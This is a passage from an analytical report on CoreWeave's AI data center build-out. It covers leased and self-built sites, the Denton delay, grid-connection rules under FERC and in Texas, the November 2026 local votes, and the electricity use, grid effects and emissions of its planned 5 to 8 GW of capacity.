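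The customer agreed to a later delivery and moved the end of its contract back by the same amount, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. CoreWeave might not get such good terms every time. This customer wanted the computers badly enough to wait, when few other companies had any to offer. If demand weakened, a customer could respond to a missed delivery date by asking for a lower price or leaving, depending on its contract.

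CoreWeave also risks having too much space. Many of its leases run for several years and cover a fixed amount of capacity. If a lease lasts longer than the customer's contract, CoreWeave has to find another customer or keep paying rent on an idle building.

**Renting space in an existing data center** avoids most construction and comes with a grid connection, but older data centers rarely suit AI hardware. CoreWeave may need liquid cooling, faster network links and more electricity per rack than the owner planned for. It described retrofitting such buildings as slow, expensive and less efficient than leasing purpose-built space. The problem will grow as CoreWeave installs Nvidia's heavy, liquid-cooled Rubin racks.

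A tenant in a shared building also has less control when something goes wrong. Depending on the lease and the number of tenants, the landlord may operate the backup generators and fuel tanks, so after a power cut CoreWeave might have to wait for both the utility and the landlord.

**Owning and building** data centers makes CoreWeave the developer. It has to pay for land and construction long before any revenue arrives, and it bears the risk that a contractor or utility is late. CoreWeave also expects to sign long-term power contracts for potential new sites before it has customers for them. This departs from the caution Intrator describes in his shareholder letter, where he writes that the company's instinct is to "never outrun our contracts".

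CoreWeave accepts these risks partly so that it can choose the design and the builders and deal directly with the utility. It also expects better profit margins in the long run, because it won't pay rent that includes a developer's profit.

According to its accounts, CoreWeave's spending on rent rose by about $566 million in 2025, while its spending on data center utilities rose by about $203 million. Renting buildings with power therefore added almost three times as much to its costs as the electricity and other utilities used in them. Some of the extra rent was for new buildings that were not yet running at full load, so the ratio should fall as they fill up. Even so, a company that wants to lower its costs has more to gain from cheaper buildings than from cheaper electricity.

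### How much of each does CoreWeave use?

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave leased or licensed all its data center space. A lease usually gives the tenant possession of a defined space, while a license only gives permission to use it. CoreWeave's annual report groups the two together, so it isn't clear how much of the capacity was in whole buildings and how much was in shared ones.

The share of its capacity that CoreWeave owns will rise slowly. It has named two projects of its own, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which could reach a combined 550 MW. That is about 12% of the 4.6 GW it had contracted by September 2026, and 7% of its 8 GW target. In August, Intrator said the "first several" self-builds were well underway, so there are probably more than two. CoreWeave could also own some of the 1.5 GW of possible capacity it had not yet contracted.

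CoreWeave will probably still lease most of its data center capacity in 2030. To own half of its 8 GW by then, it would have to build the two projects it has named, plus more than the entire 3.4 GW it had not yet contracted as of September.

CoreWeave has spread its leases among many landlords. In November 2025 Intrator said that no single data center provider accounted for more than about 20% of contracted power, and that CoreWeave had set up a large team to help its developers finish their sites. Spreading the leases limits the damage that one landlord can do, but it doesn't help much if all of them are waiting for the same transformers or electricians.

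### The main sites

CoreWeave's data centers have become much larger. At the end of 2023 it had 10, with about 70 MW of active power, or about 7 MW each. The average was about 11 MW a year later and 20 MW at the end of 2025. By June 2026, according to CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026), it had 51 data centers and more than 1.5 GW, or about 29 MW each.

At that average size, CoreWeave would need about 270 data centers to reach 8 GW. It is more likely to build far fewer sites of 100 MW or more each. Large sites suit training AI models, which requires thousands of GPUs to work closely together. Small sites near cities are more useful for inference, or running finished models, because users get answers faster.

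CoreWeave's annual report describes its data center properties only by country, but the company has given sizes for several large projects in other places:

| Project | Capacity | Owner or developer | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific's sites, United States | about 590 MW | Core Scientific | Leased by November 2025 |
| Indonesia | 360 MW | Not named | Contracted, with first power due around early 2028 |
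| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | 100 MW at first, possibly 300 MW | CoreWeave self-build | In development in November 2025 |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | up to 250 MW | Joint venture that includes CoreWeave | In development, with the first phase due in 2026 |

These projects total at most 1.5 GW, about a third of the power CoreWeave has contracted. Its other large landlords include Galaxy Digital, in West Texas, and Applied Digital, in North Dakota.

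Core Scientific was probably CoreWeave's largest landlord in late 2025, since its 590 MW was almost exactly 20% of the 2.9 GW CoreWeave then had under contract. Core Scientific became known for mining Bitcoin, which also uses a lot of electricity. Former mines appeal to tenants in a hurry mainly because they already have grid connections, although the buildings usually need heavy conversion before they can hold AI servers.

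CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, which would have made CoreWeave the owner of about a fifth of its own contracted capacity. The companies ended the deal in October. Intrator said that Core Scientific's shareholders wanted too high a price, and that CoreWeave would keep its leases and could grow as planned without the purchase. The leases protected CoreWeave's access to the capacity, but it will keep paying rent that it would have avoided as the owner.

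Kenilworth is CoreWeave's first data center built from scratch for AI. The joint venture bought the site in August 2025, and CoreWeave (2025) said that month that it expected to deliver the first phase in 2026, at most about 16 months after the purchase, though the full 250 MW will take longer. Building a data center therefore need not take much longer than leasing one if the site is well chosen.

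A joint venture splits a project's cost among its partners, but CoreWeave still carries large risks. CoreWeave's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) refers to an estimate of the most the company might have to contribute to construction and development in Kenilworth. In its annual report, the company also admitted that it had little experience building data centers and warned that some faults might not appear until the equipment was in full use.

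**Lancaster** will be a larger project if CoreWeave builds all of it. In 2025 CoreWeave said it intended to spend up to $6 billion equipping the site, which would start with 100 MW and could grow to 300 MW.

In August 2026, Intrator did not say which of the data centers CoreWeave is building itself would open first. Kenilworth is more likely to be first because its first phase was due in 2026.

### Sites outside the United States

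CoreWeave has contracted at least 1.3 GW outside the United States, about 28% of its total. In August, it had contracted "more than 1 gigawatt" abroad out of 4.2 GW. Both foreign figures are minimums, but they suggest that much of the capacity CoreWeave signed between August and the end of September was abroad.

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had data centers in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Spain, Sweden and Norway. Its new contracts in Spain add to an existing business, while India and Indonesia are new markets. The 360 MW contracted in Indonesia was its first in the Asia-Pacific region and made up almost 9% of its total contracted power in August.

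In Europe, CoreWeave has mostly expanded where it already operated. It has committed £2.5 billion to the United Kingdom, and in November 2025 Intrator described a major new site in Scotland that a developer is building in partnership with the British government. In Sweden, where CoreWeave was already leasing space, it made another deal in 2026 with Conapto, a local data center company.

Intrator said in August that CoreWeave was expanding abroad to be where its customers and their users are, and that he expected foreign markets to become "a major driver of growth". Building in more countries also gives CoreWeave more grids to draw on when American utilities can't connect a site soon enough. But it has to deal with unfamiliar utilities and permit systems, and in Indonesia it has to secure a single very large block of power through them.

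### Where the electricity comes from

CoreWeave gets most of its electricity from the grid. In its annual report, it names utilities, grid operators and regulators among those it depends on for power. It also attributes a large part of its greenhouse gas emissions to electricity it buys rather than fuel burned at its own facilities.

CoreWeave uses power purchase agreements to protect itself against rising electricity prices. These are long-term contracts to buy electricity on agreed terms, often from a particular power plant. CoreWeave describes its agreements only as a hedge against price changes, whereas many companies sign them with wind and solar farms to support clean energy claims. CoreWeave also warns that its agreements may not work as intended and may not protect it from price changes over the long term.

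CoreWeave is vague about how much of its electricity is renewable. It wrote in its annual report that "many" of its data centers draw on renewable energy, and elsewhere in the report that "several" of those it rents in the United States and Europe run on emission-free sources, which can include nuclear power. Neither word gives a share of its electricity, and a few small sites in Norway could fit either description even if most of the company's power came from gas.

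As a tenant, CoreWeave often has to accept the electricity supply its landlord has arranged. It has started to bring up emissions when negotiating new leases and renewals, and it expects to be able to buy more clean power as it gains control of more sites. Kenilworth and Lancaster will be early tests, because CoreWeave can't leave the choice of electricity supplier there to a landlord.

CoreWeave uses on-site generation mainly as a backup. Its generators run on stored fuel during a power cut, and it has contracts with fuel suppliers for longer outages. Some other developers use gas turbines or fuel cells as a site's main supply so that they can open before the grid connection is ready. CoreWeave has said it will explore alternative power sources, but it warned that these were at an early stage and might be too scarce or too expensive to meet all its needs.

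In November 2025, Intrator told analysts that there was "plenty of power right now" and that there would be enough for the next couple of years. He said the difficulty was getting finished buildings. Three months later, CoreWeave's annual report listed a lack of power first in its summary of risks.

Companies list risks for legal reasons, so the order may not mean much. The two statements also cover different periods. Developers opening sites in 2026 and 2027 will generally have arranged their electricity already, and their main worry is construction. Much of the capacity CoreWeave has yet to contract for 2030 still needs a grid connection. Nvidia's offer to help with land, power and building shells is more likely to matter for those later sites.

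## What can delay the sites or stop them?

Late buildings, slow grid connections and local opposition can delay CoreWeave's sites. A delay at a construction site in Denton, Texas, made the company cut its forecasts in November 2025, but the site was in full operation by July 2026. Grid connections and local politics are a bigger threat to the 3.4 GW that, as of September 2026, CoreWeave still had to sign to reach its 8 GW target.

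### The delay of autumn 2025

In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its forecast for that year's capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion because a developer was late handing over powered shells. It also lowered its revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, as Gerut (2025) reported in *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*.

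At the midpoints, CoreWeave's 2025 spending forecast fell by about 40% and its revenue forecast by only 3%. Much of the difference is due to the company's accounting, which excluded servers still waiting for a building from 2025 spending. CoreWeave expected to count most of them in the first quarter of 2026. The late capacity had also been due to open near the end of 2025, so it could have added little to that year's revenue.

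CoreWeave kept the full value of the customer's contract, but it had to wait longer for the money.

CoreWeave did not name the developer. When an analyst asked whether it was Core Scientific, Intrator declined to discuss individual providers. A month later, Dow Jones' *CoreWeave's Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025) identified Core Scientific as the builder and Denton, a city north of Dallas, as the site. CoreWeave planned to rent about 260 MW of computing there to OpenAI.

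Heavy rain and wind over the summer kept contractors from pouring concrete, which delayed work by about 60 days. Design changes also delayed some of Core Scientific's buildings in Texas and elsewhere, and Denton's completion date slipped by several months. Core Scientific told its investors about design changes in February 2025 and about the weather in August, three months before CoreWeave cut its forecasts.

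CoreWeave's confusing explanation made the news worse. On the earnings call, Intrator said the problem was at "one data center", but Agrawal then said it was with a single provider, which could mean several sites. CoreWeave's shares fell 16% the next day.

### What happened at Denton in 2026

Intrator had expected the "overwhelming majority" of the delay to be over by the end of March 2026. Denton seems to have taken longer. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate how much power the site's AI computers could use:

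| Date | Power for AI computers |
|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 8 MW |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW |
| Early March 2026 | 131 MW |
| Early July 2026 | 262 MW |
| End of May 2027 (projected) | 282 MW |

CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs online at Denton by mid-January, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). Half the campus was running by early March, and seven buildings were running by early July. The last 20 MW in the table is for an eighth.

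The second half of Denton therefore opened between early March and early July. It may have supplied up to a quarter of the nearly 500 MW that CoreWeave added in the second quarter of 2026, so part of that record increase was probably capacity that had been delayed.

Intrator argued in November 2025 that such delays would matter less as CoreWeave grew. A site the size of Denton equaled 44% of the company's active power in September 2025, but only about 15% a year later. His point is fair for revenue, most of which comes from sites already running, but less reassuring for the 2030 target, which depends on how much power CoreWeave adds. Over the past year it added about 280 MW a quarter, so a three-month delay at a site like Denton would still remove most of a quarter's growth.

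Intrator also called the delays "systemic", and later reporting supports that. In June, Blunt (2026) reported in *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* that American data centers were slipping further behind their timetables, partly because of supply-chain backlogs, permitting fights and the availability of power. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that by September, shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies.

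### How a grid connection holds up a large site

The Denton site used to be a Bitcoin mine, so it already had a grid connection. A new site has to get one, which can take years even if the region has enough power plants.

The wait for a grid connection starts with a study. Engineers add the proposed data center to a computer model of the grid and simulate high demand with an important line or transformer out of service. If another part of the grid would then overload, the utility has to strengthen that part before the data center can draw its full power.

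Requests for grid power often wait in a queue, because each one affects the next. Suppose a 300 MW project would use the last spare capacity on a line. The next project then needs a new line. If the first project drops out, the next one no longer needs that line, and engineers may have to repeat their study. Developers lengthen the queue by asking several utilities for power when they intend to build only one data center.

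If a site needs new grid equipment, building it can add further delay. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take years. A new high-voltage line also needs permits and land along its whole route.

Utilities can easily charge a data center for a line that serves it alone. Upgrades deeper in the grid are more contentious because other customers use them too. If the utility spreads the cost over all customers, households pay part of it and have to cover what remains if the data center closes early. If the data center pays in advance, its developer has to raise more money and will try to recover it through the rent.

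Denton is an example of the second approach. In 2025, Energy Central's *CoreWeave data center to double Texas city's power needs* summarized a Bloomberg report that the site would use as much power as the rest of the city. It was expected to use up the spare capacity on the city's transmission system. The city was building new infrastructure and charging CoreWeave for it. A site with an existing connection can therefore still need a larger one when it switches from mining to AI.

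### New rules for very large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. A large data center's grid connection involves both, and FERC spent much of 2026 trying to speed up these connections without taking over the states' role.

In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider rules for users of more than 20 MW, which would include CoreWeave's average data center at about 29 MW. FERC's questions in *Docket No. RM26-4-000* included whether large users should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, perhaps getting the money back as credits over time. FERC also asked whether users who agree to cut consumption when the grid is short of power could have their studies finished within 60 days.

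To accept that offer, CoreWeave would need backup power or customers who accept interruptions, because its customers pay for computers that run around the clock.

**PJM** is the grid operator that matters most for the sites CoreWeave is building itself. It covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, including Kenilworth and Lancaster. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for "co-location", in which a data center connects on a power plant's side of the plant's grid connection. FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) explains that the rules must recognize these data centers' ability to limit how much power they draw from the grid.

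Co-locating a data center with a power plant does not always avoid the wait. Before diverting an existing plant's output from the grid to a data center, the plant's owner must pay for any upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable and wait for them to be finished, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or change them. It sent each a separate order, and PJM's builds on the December decision (FERC, 2026). FERC gave detailed guidance on what it expected but did not impose a single national set of terms, according to the law firm Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). The accountant Hissom expected the orders to make large users pay more of the upgrade costs.

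FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash", Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators did not solve the problems, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

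PJM's own plan would have let it cut supply to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, saying that the part on cutting supply intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision spared new CoreWeave sites in PJM's region a rule that could have left them short of power, but it also prolonged uncertainty about the rules.

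On November 16, PJM proposed studying requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, users who bring their own generation, and clearer costs. Patel (2026) stresses how distinct the five operators' plans are in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, so CoreWeave and its landlords will probably have to work with different rules in each region.

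The proposals need FERC's approval. If PJM's proposal took effect in time for a site to enter a one-year review in mid-2027, the site would get its result in mid-2028. That would leave about two and a half years to build any new lines before the end of 2030. The schedule is possible, but a site that needs a major new line could easily miss the 2030 deadline.

Most of **Texas** has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas and largely outside FERC's authority. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new electricity users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control their site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. These conditions are meant to clear speculative projects out of the queue, which should help a company with a real site and a customer. But the law also lets the grid operator cut off newly connected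 large users in an emergency.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters backed tighter limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures across 10 states on November 3, according to a Ballotpedia tally cited in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026). Democrats who favor limits on new data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

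A local measure can rule out one place, but a developer can respond by going to the next county. State limits, which could follow the governors' races, are harder to avoid, especially in Texas, where CoreWeave leases its Denton site from Core Scientific and also rents from Galaxy Digital. Tiarsmith (2026) warned in *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power* that the Texas governor's race could affect more than a quarter of the country's planned capacity. That figure is better read as the capacity at risk than as a forecast of cancellations, since a governor would generally need the legislature to pass new limits.

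CoreWeave's shares fell about 5% in early trading the day after the election. A week later, they rose 20% in one day after the company reported its third-quarter results.

CoreWeave has not published a full list of its locations, so it is hard to check whether any of the 41 measures affects one of its sites. Local voters might object for the reasons seen in Denton, where a single CoreWeave data center doubled the demand on the city's electricity system and residents had to rely on the city to make the company pay for the new equipment.

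### Intrator's reply

On the November 10 earnings call, an analyst asked Intrator about the new political pressure. He replied, "We do not anticipate any impact from the seismic regulatory shift that's occurred." He argued that almost all of CoreWeave's power was either already online or permitted and under construction, and that a slowdown in building would keep GPU prices high. He also said the company had to take local communities into account as it built.

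His first argument applies only to the power CoreWeave has contracted. At the end of September that was about 4.6 GW, of which just over 1.7 GW was running. At least 1.3 GW of the total is outside the United States, where American voters have no say. His confidence about the contracted capacity is reasonable, although rain or a late transformer can still delay a site that has a permit.

The remaining 3.4 GW of the 8 GW target, about 43%, had no signed contract in September. Some of that capacity may come from land and options CoreWeave already holds, but those projects could still need local approval and a grid connection. Any sites it has yet to choose also have no permits.

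J.P. Morgan Asset Management judged after the vote that doubts about permits, electricity and financing would weigh most on projects due in 2028 or later, EconoTimes reported. About 60% of CoreWeave's target falls in that period. The company expects to have about 3.1 GW running by the end of 2027, which leaves about 4.9 GW still to open.

If fewer data centers open, CoreWeave could make more profit on each GPU but miss its 8 GW target. As Intrator argues, companies that already have GPUs running can charge more when they sign or renew contracts during a shortage. Customers are also more willing to wait for late capacity, as the customer at Denton did. But CoreWeave would have to compete harder for the remaining buildings and grid connections, and would probably pay more for them.

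## How much electricity would 5 gigawatts use, and is it like five nuclear reactors?

Data centers with 5 GW of capacity would use about 35 TWh of electricity a year if they ran at 80% of capacity on average, or 43.8 TWh at constant full power. The 80% is an assumption, and measurements from older data centers in Texas are much lower. Five large nuclear reactors generate about 40 TWh a year, so they are a fair comparison for size. If all the sites were in the United States and ran at 80%, they would add a little less than 1% to the country's current electricity use.

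### The calculation

A data center's yearly electricity use depends on its capacity and on how hard it runs:

- yearly energy = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor

Data centers drawing 5 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 5 × 8,760 = 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or 43.8 TWh. Their *capacity factor*, which is average use as a share of the maximum possible, would be 100%.

| Total demand of the sites | At 50% | At 80% | At 100% |
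|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 21.9 TWh | 35.0 TWh | 43.8 TWh |
| 6 GW (5 GW of computers, PUE 1.2) | 26.3 TWh | 42.0 TWh | 52.6 TWh |
| 8 GW | 35.0 TWh | 56.1 TWh | 70.1 TWh |
| 9.6 GW (8 GW of computers, PUE 1.2) | 42.0 TWh | 67.3 TWh | 84.1 TWh |

Google's data centers worldwide used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). At an average of 80% of capacity, CoreWeave's 5 GW would use about five-sixths as much a year. The 1.7 GW that CoreWeave had running in September 2026 would use about 12 TWh a year at the same rate.

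### How hard do AI data centers run?

Published figures for average use range from 20% to 90% of the maximum, partly because they use different maximums. A *load factor* divides average use by the site's highest actual use, while a *capacity factor* divides it by the most the site could draw. A data center that has a 100 MW grid connection, peaks at 70 MW and averages 60 MW has a load factor of 86% and a capacity factor of 60%.

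Smith (2025), a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, warned in a conference talk that the industry likes to quote the nameplate capacity of its buildings in gigawatts, which doesn't necessarily match a site's peak demand or convert into the energy it will use.

The high figures are mostly load factors. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, lists values from 79% to 90%, with utilities reporting 80% to 85% in practice. The energy consultancy E3 gives 80% to 90% in *An Empirical Analysis of Data Center Grid Utilization, Cost-of-Service and Revenue Contributions* (2026).

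The low figures come from metered electricity use at 54 data centers in Texas. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, used these readings to help forecast demand for the state's grid operator. It compared each site's daily peak with the amount of power the site had permission to draw from the grid. Daily peaks averaged about 20% of that limit for the first 1,000 days of operation and rose to 30% after five and a half years. Even the highest peaks leveled off at 40% to 50%, on average.

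At an average of 30% of its full power, CoreWeave's 5 GW would use only 13 TWh a year. But the Texas sites are a poor match for CoreWeave's, because only six of the 54 were large AI data centers and 13 were cryptocurrency mines. The long-run averages also include only sites with at least four and a half years of readings, which means they opened before the AI boom.

CoreWeave has good reasons to run its sites harder. GPUs are scarce and expensive, and customers with take-or-pay contracts have little reason to leave them idle. But CoreWeave counts electricity as active power before all the computers at a site are working, and engineers leave some spare capacity for safety. An average of 80% is plausible for full, mature sites but probably too high for a year in which CoreWeave opens many new ones.

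### Does the 5 GW include cooling?

If the 5 GW covers only the power that reaches the computers, the sites will need more from the grid. At a PUE (total site power divided by computing power) of 1.2, they would need 6 GW. Most of the extra gigawatt would go to cooling, and at an average load of 80% it would add about 7 TWh a year.

CoreWeave's descriptions of active power don't make clear whether it covers the whole data center or only the computers. Its annual report describes data centers "supported by" a number of megawatts, which could mean either. Its Senate testimony described its GPUs as "utilizing 360MW of active power", which sounds more like a measure of the computers.

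The 260 MW that CoreWeave planned to rent to OpenAI at Denton almost matches Epoch AI's estimate for the site's AI computers alone. If CoreWeave counts its other sites this way, the larger totals in the table are the right ones. But one site is weak evidence for the whole company, and the uncertainty over cooling is smaller than the uncertainty over how hard the computers will run.

### The comparison with nuclear reactors

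The comparison seems to come from a rule of thumb that was already popular before the January announcement. In September 2025, *OpenAI and Nvidia's $100B AI plan* (Edwards, 2025) likened the two companies' 10 GW plan to 10 reactors. A month later, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that 1 GW is roughly the output of one reactor, according to Techflie's *Why Nvidia is worth $5 trillion* (2025). Applying the same rule to CoreWeave's 5 GW gives five reactors.

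Five gigawatts is about the capacity of five large American nuclear reactors, since a typical one can supply about 1 GW. The comparison also works fairly well for energy. US reactors have a capacity factor of about 92% because they stop only for refueling and repairs, so a 1 GW reactor generates about 8.1 TWh a year, and five generate about 40 TWh.

| CoreWeave's capacity and use | Yearly energy | Equivalent in 1 GW reactors |
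|---|---|---|
| 5 GW at 50% | 21.9 TWh | 2.7 |
| 5 GW at 80% | 35.0 TWh | 4.3 |
| 5 GW of computers at 80%, PUE 1.2 | 42.0 TWh | 5.2 |
| 5 GW at 100% | 43.8 TWh | 5.4 |
| 8 GW at 80% | 56.1 TWh | 7.0 |

CoreWeave is spreading its capacity over many sites in several countries, whereas the reactor comparison suggests a few enormous plants. One reactor could supply about 34 data centers of the company's average size. Each site draws power from its local grid, so a spare gigawatt in one state does little for a site in another.

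CoreWeave is also adding the capacity in stages. CoreWeave has since said that the 5 GW is on top of its earlier contracts, in which case little of it is likely to be running yet. If 5 GW is instead the company's total capacity, about a third was running by September 2026.

The comparison with five reactors describes only the amount of power, not where it will come from. CoreWeave's main source of electricity is the public grid, which carries a changing mix of gas, nuclear, coal, wind, solar and hydroelectric power. New reactors could add little by 2030, because the two most recent large ones in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build.

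### How large is that for the country and the world?

The United States uses roughly 4,200 TWh of electricity a year, so the 35 TWh would be about 0.8% of national use if every site were American. But about 28% of the power CoreWeave had contracted by September 2026 was abroad. If the 5 GW follows the same pattern, the American sites would total 3.6 GW and use about 25 TWh a year, or 0.6%.

On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE compared 5 GW to the yearly electricity use of about 4 million American households, citing the US Energy Information Administration. The comparison holds only if the data centers run at full power all year, which works out to about 11,000 kilowatt-hours per home. At 80% of full power, they would use as much electricity as about 3.2 million homes.

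CoreWeave's share of all data center demand would be larger. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which publishes one of the main US forecasts, estimated in December 2024 that American data centers had used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). The laboratory's latest update, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), puts data centers at 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, according to Independent Women's *Data center power use below last year's forecasts* (2026). The share ranges from 9.5% to 15.3% in different scenarios.

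The American part of CoreWeave's 5 GW would use about 4% of the forecast 649 TWh, and the American part of its full 8 GW would use about 6% on the same assumptions. The forecast covers the whole industry, so it already includes these amounts.

The International Energy Agency forecast in April 2025 that data centers worldwide would use about 945 TWh in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. CoreWeave's 5 GW would use almost 4% of that total and its 8 GW about 6%, this time including its sites abroad.

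All these forecasts are uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues compared several, including those from Berkeley Lab, the International Energy Agency and EPRI, and found growth rates from 5% to 15% a year between 2025 and 2035. Over ten years, the low rate would increase demand by about 60%, while the high rate would quadruple it. Forecasters can base their estimates for the next three or four years on chip orders and buildings under construction, as Smith pointed out, but after that they have to guess how quickly people will take up AI.

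Utilities expect even more. CloudHQ's *Grid Impacts of High Load Factor Load* (2026) adds up their forecasts and gets 90 GW of new data center demand within five years, on top of more than 50 GW already installed. CloudHQ is a data center developer, and utilities' forecasts can count the same project more than once.

National averages also don't show where the demand will fall. According to Energy Central's summary of EPRI's 2026 forecast, data centers could use more than 10% of the electricity in Pennsylvania, Ohio and several other states by 2030. CoreWeave's Lancaster project is in Pennsylvania.

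### Would other customers pay more?

A large new user can raise or lower other customers' bills. A utility has to pay for its power lines and substations however much electricity they carry. If a data center uses spare capacity and pays its share, the utility can spread those costs over more sales and charge everyone less per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to build new equipment, other customers save money only when the data center pays more than the equipment costs.

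E3 is fairly optimistic. It argues that data centers use the grid more fully than homes, whose utilization it puts at 30% to 40%. It tested this with a model of a 100 MW data center in Virginia, under a special rate that the utility Dominion Energy charges its largest users. In most scenarios, the data center paid more than it cost to serve. The rate also requires collateral and exit fees, which protect other customers if the data center opens late or not at all.

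The result depends on the study's assumptions and on a well-designed rate. E3 (2026) names CloudHQ, a developer with an interest in the result, in a one-page summary of the study, so CloudHQ may have been involved. If a new data center uses as small a share of its connection's capacity as the ones in Texas do, the utility will sell much less electricity through the equipment it has built than E3 expects.

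Utilities can reduce that risk with minimum charges. Columbus Free Press reported that Dominion and two other Virginia suppliers proposed charging data centers for at least 60% to 80% of the capacity they reserve, even if they are never built. By June 2026, 25 utilities in 19 states had special rates for data centers, according to E3.

Past prices are better evidence than a model, but the evidence is mixed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that some of the largest rate increases came where electricity use had fallen. Berkeley Lab found similar results, except in PJM's region. A working paper from Georgia Tech found that rates rose slightly on average in a sample of counties after their first data center arrived. These studies mostly cover years when data centers were smaller, so they can't show what will happen if demand grows as fast as Berkeley Lab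 expects.

That exception matters for CoreWeave because Kenilworth and Lancaster are in PJM's region. PJM holds auctions in which power plants bid to be available when demand is highest. When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for every buyer in the region. Columbus Free Press reported that the price for the year starting in June 2026 rose 22% to its cap of $329.17 per megawatt per day, and that analysts estimated it would have been nearly $389 without the cap. PJM expected most customers' bills to rise by 1.5% to 5% as a result.

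A special rate for data centers can't fully prevent this. Even if CoreWeave paid for every line and transformer that serves its sites, its demand could still raise the auction price for everyone else. The effect of one company would be small, but CoreWeave is adding to demand in a region that is already short of supply. In a region with spare power plants and lines, the same data center would be more likely to lower bills.

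Some residents get part of the money back through lower taxes. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has an unusually large number of data centers, cut its property tax rate for homeowners from 1.14% to 0.81% between 2016 and 2025, according to Independent Women. The cut helps people who live in the same county as the data centers, while higher auction prices affect the whole region.

### Could the grid cope?

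A grid has to meet demand at every moment, so reliability depends more on the busiest hours than on yearly totals. At 80% of capacity, 5 GW of data centers would draw about 4 GW on average, and perhaps more on a hot afternoon, when their cooling systems use the most power and homes are running air conditioners.

Energy Central reports that new power plants and transmission lines can take up to ten years to complete, much longer than CoreWeave usually waits for a leased building. Until then, additional data centers reduce the reserve that a grid operator keeps for heat waves and breakdowns.

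Data centers can also destabilize the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. Many have equipment that detects a grid disturbance and moves the computers to backup power within a fraction of a second. If dozens of sites do this together, the grid suddenly has too much electricity, and operators have to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage and frequency stable. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centers in northern Virginia dropped off the grid after a transmission line fault. CoreWeave's total active power in June 2026 was about the same.

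The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert about data centers on May 4, 2026, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026). It was concerned about how these sites use electricity as well as how much. Owners can fix much of the problem by setting their equipment to stay connected through brief disturbances.

If data centers could cut their electricity use for a few hours when demand peaks, the grid would need fewer new power plants. Tyler Norris and his colleagues at Duke University found that the existing US grid had room for up to 98 GW of new large users that could do this, as Norris explained on Latitude Media's *The potential for flexible data centers*. Those users would have to give up only about 0.5% of their yearly consumption, equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours. The 98 GW is a national total,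 so an overloaded line could still limit the power available at a particular site.

Pausing a training run is easier than pausing a service that people are using, but CoreWeave's customers might want a large discount for even a short interruption.

Planners can also make expensive mistakes by treating developers' capacity figures as expected demand. Rosenberg and colleagues forecast that Texas will have 48 GW of data centers in 2035, but that these will draw only about 14 GW when the grid is busiest. If that forecast is right, preparing for the full 48 GW would mean building more than three times what the data centers need. But planners who relied on the 14 GW figure would build far too little if AI data centers ran much closer to full capacity than the older sites in the study.

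### Emissions

The emissions from 5 GW of data centers depend far more on the source of the electricity than on any other assumption. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put typical life-cycle emissions, which include fuel production and construction as well as the power plant's own emissions, at about 490 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour for efficient gas plants and about 12 for nuclear and wind.

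| Supply for 35 TWh a year | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|
| All gas | 17 million tonnes |
| 65% low-carbon, the rest gas | 6 million tonnes |
| All nuclear or wind | 0.4 million tonnes |

The top figure is about what 3.7 million typical American cars emit from their tailpipes. The middle figure is based on Google's record. S&P Global reports that carbon-free sources supplied 65% of the electricity for Google's data centers in 2025.

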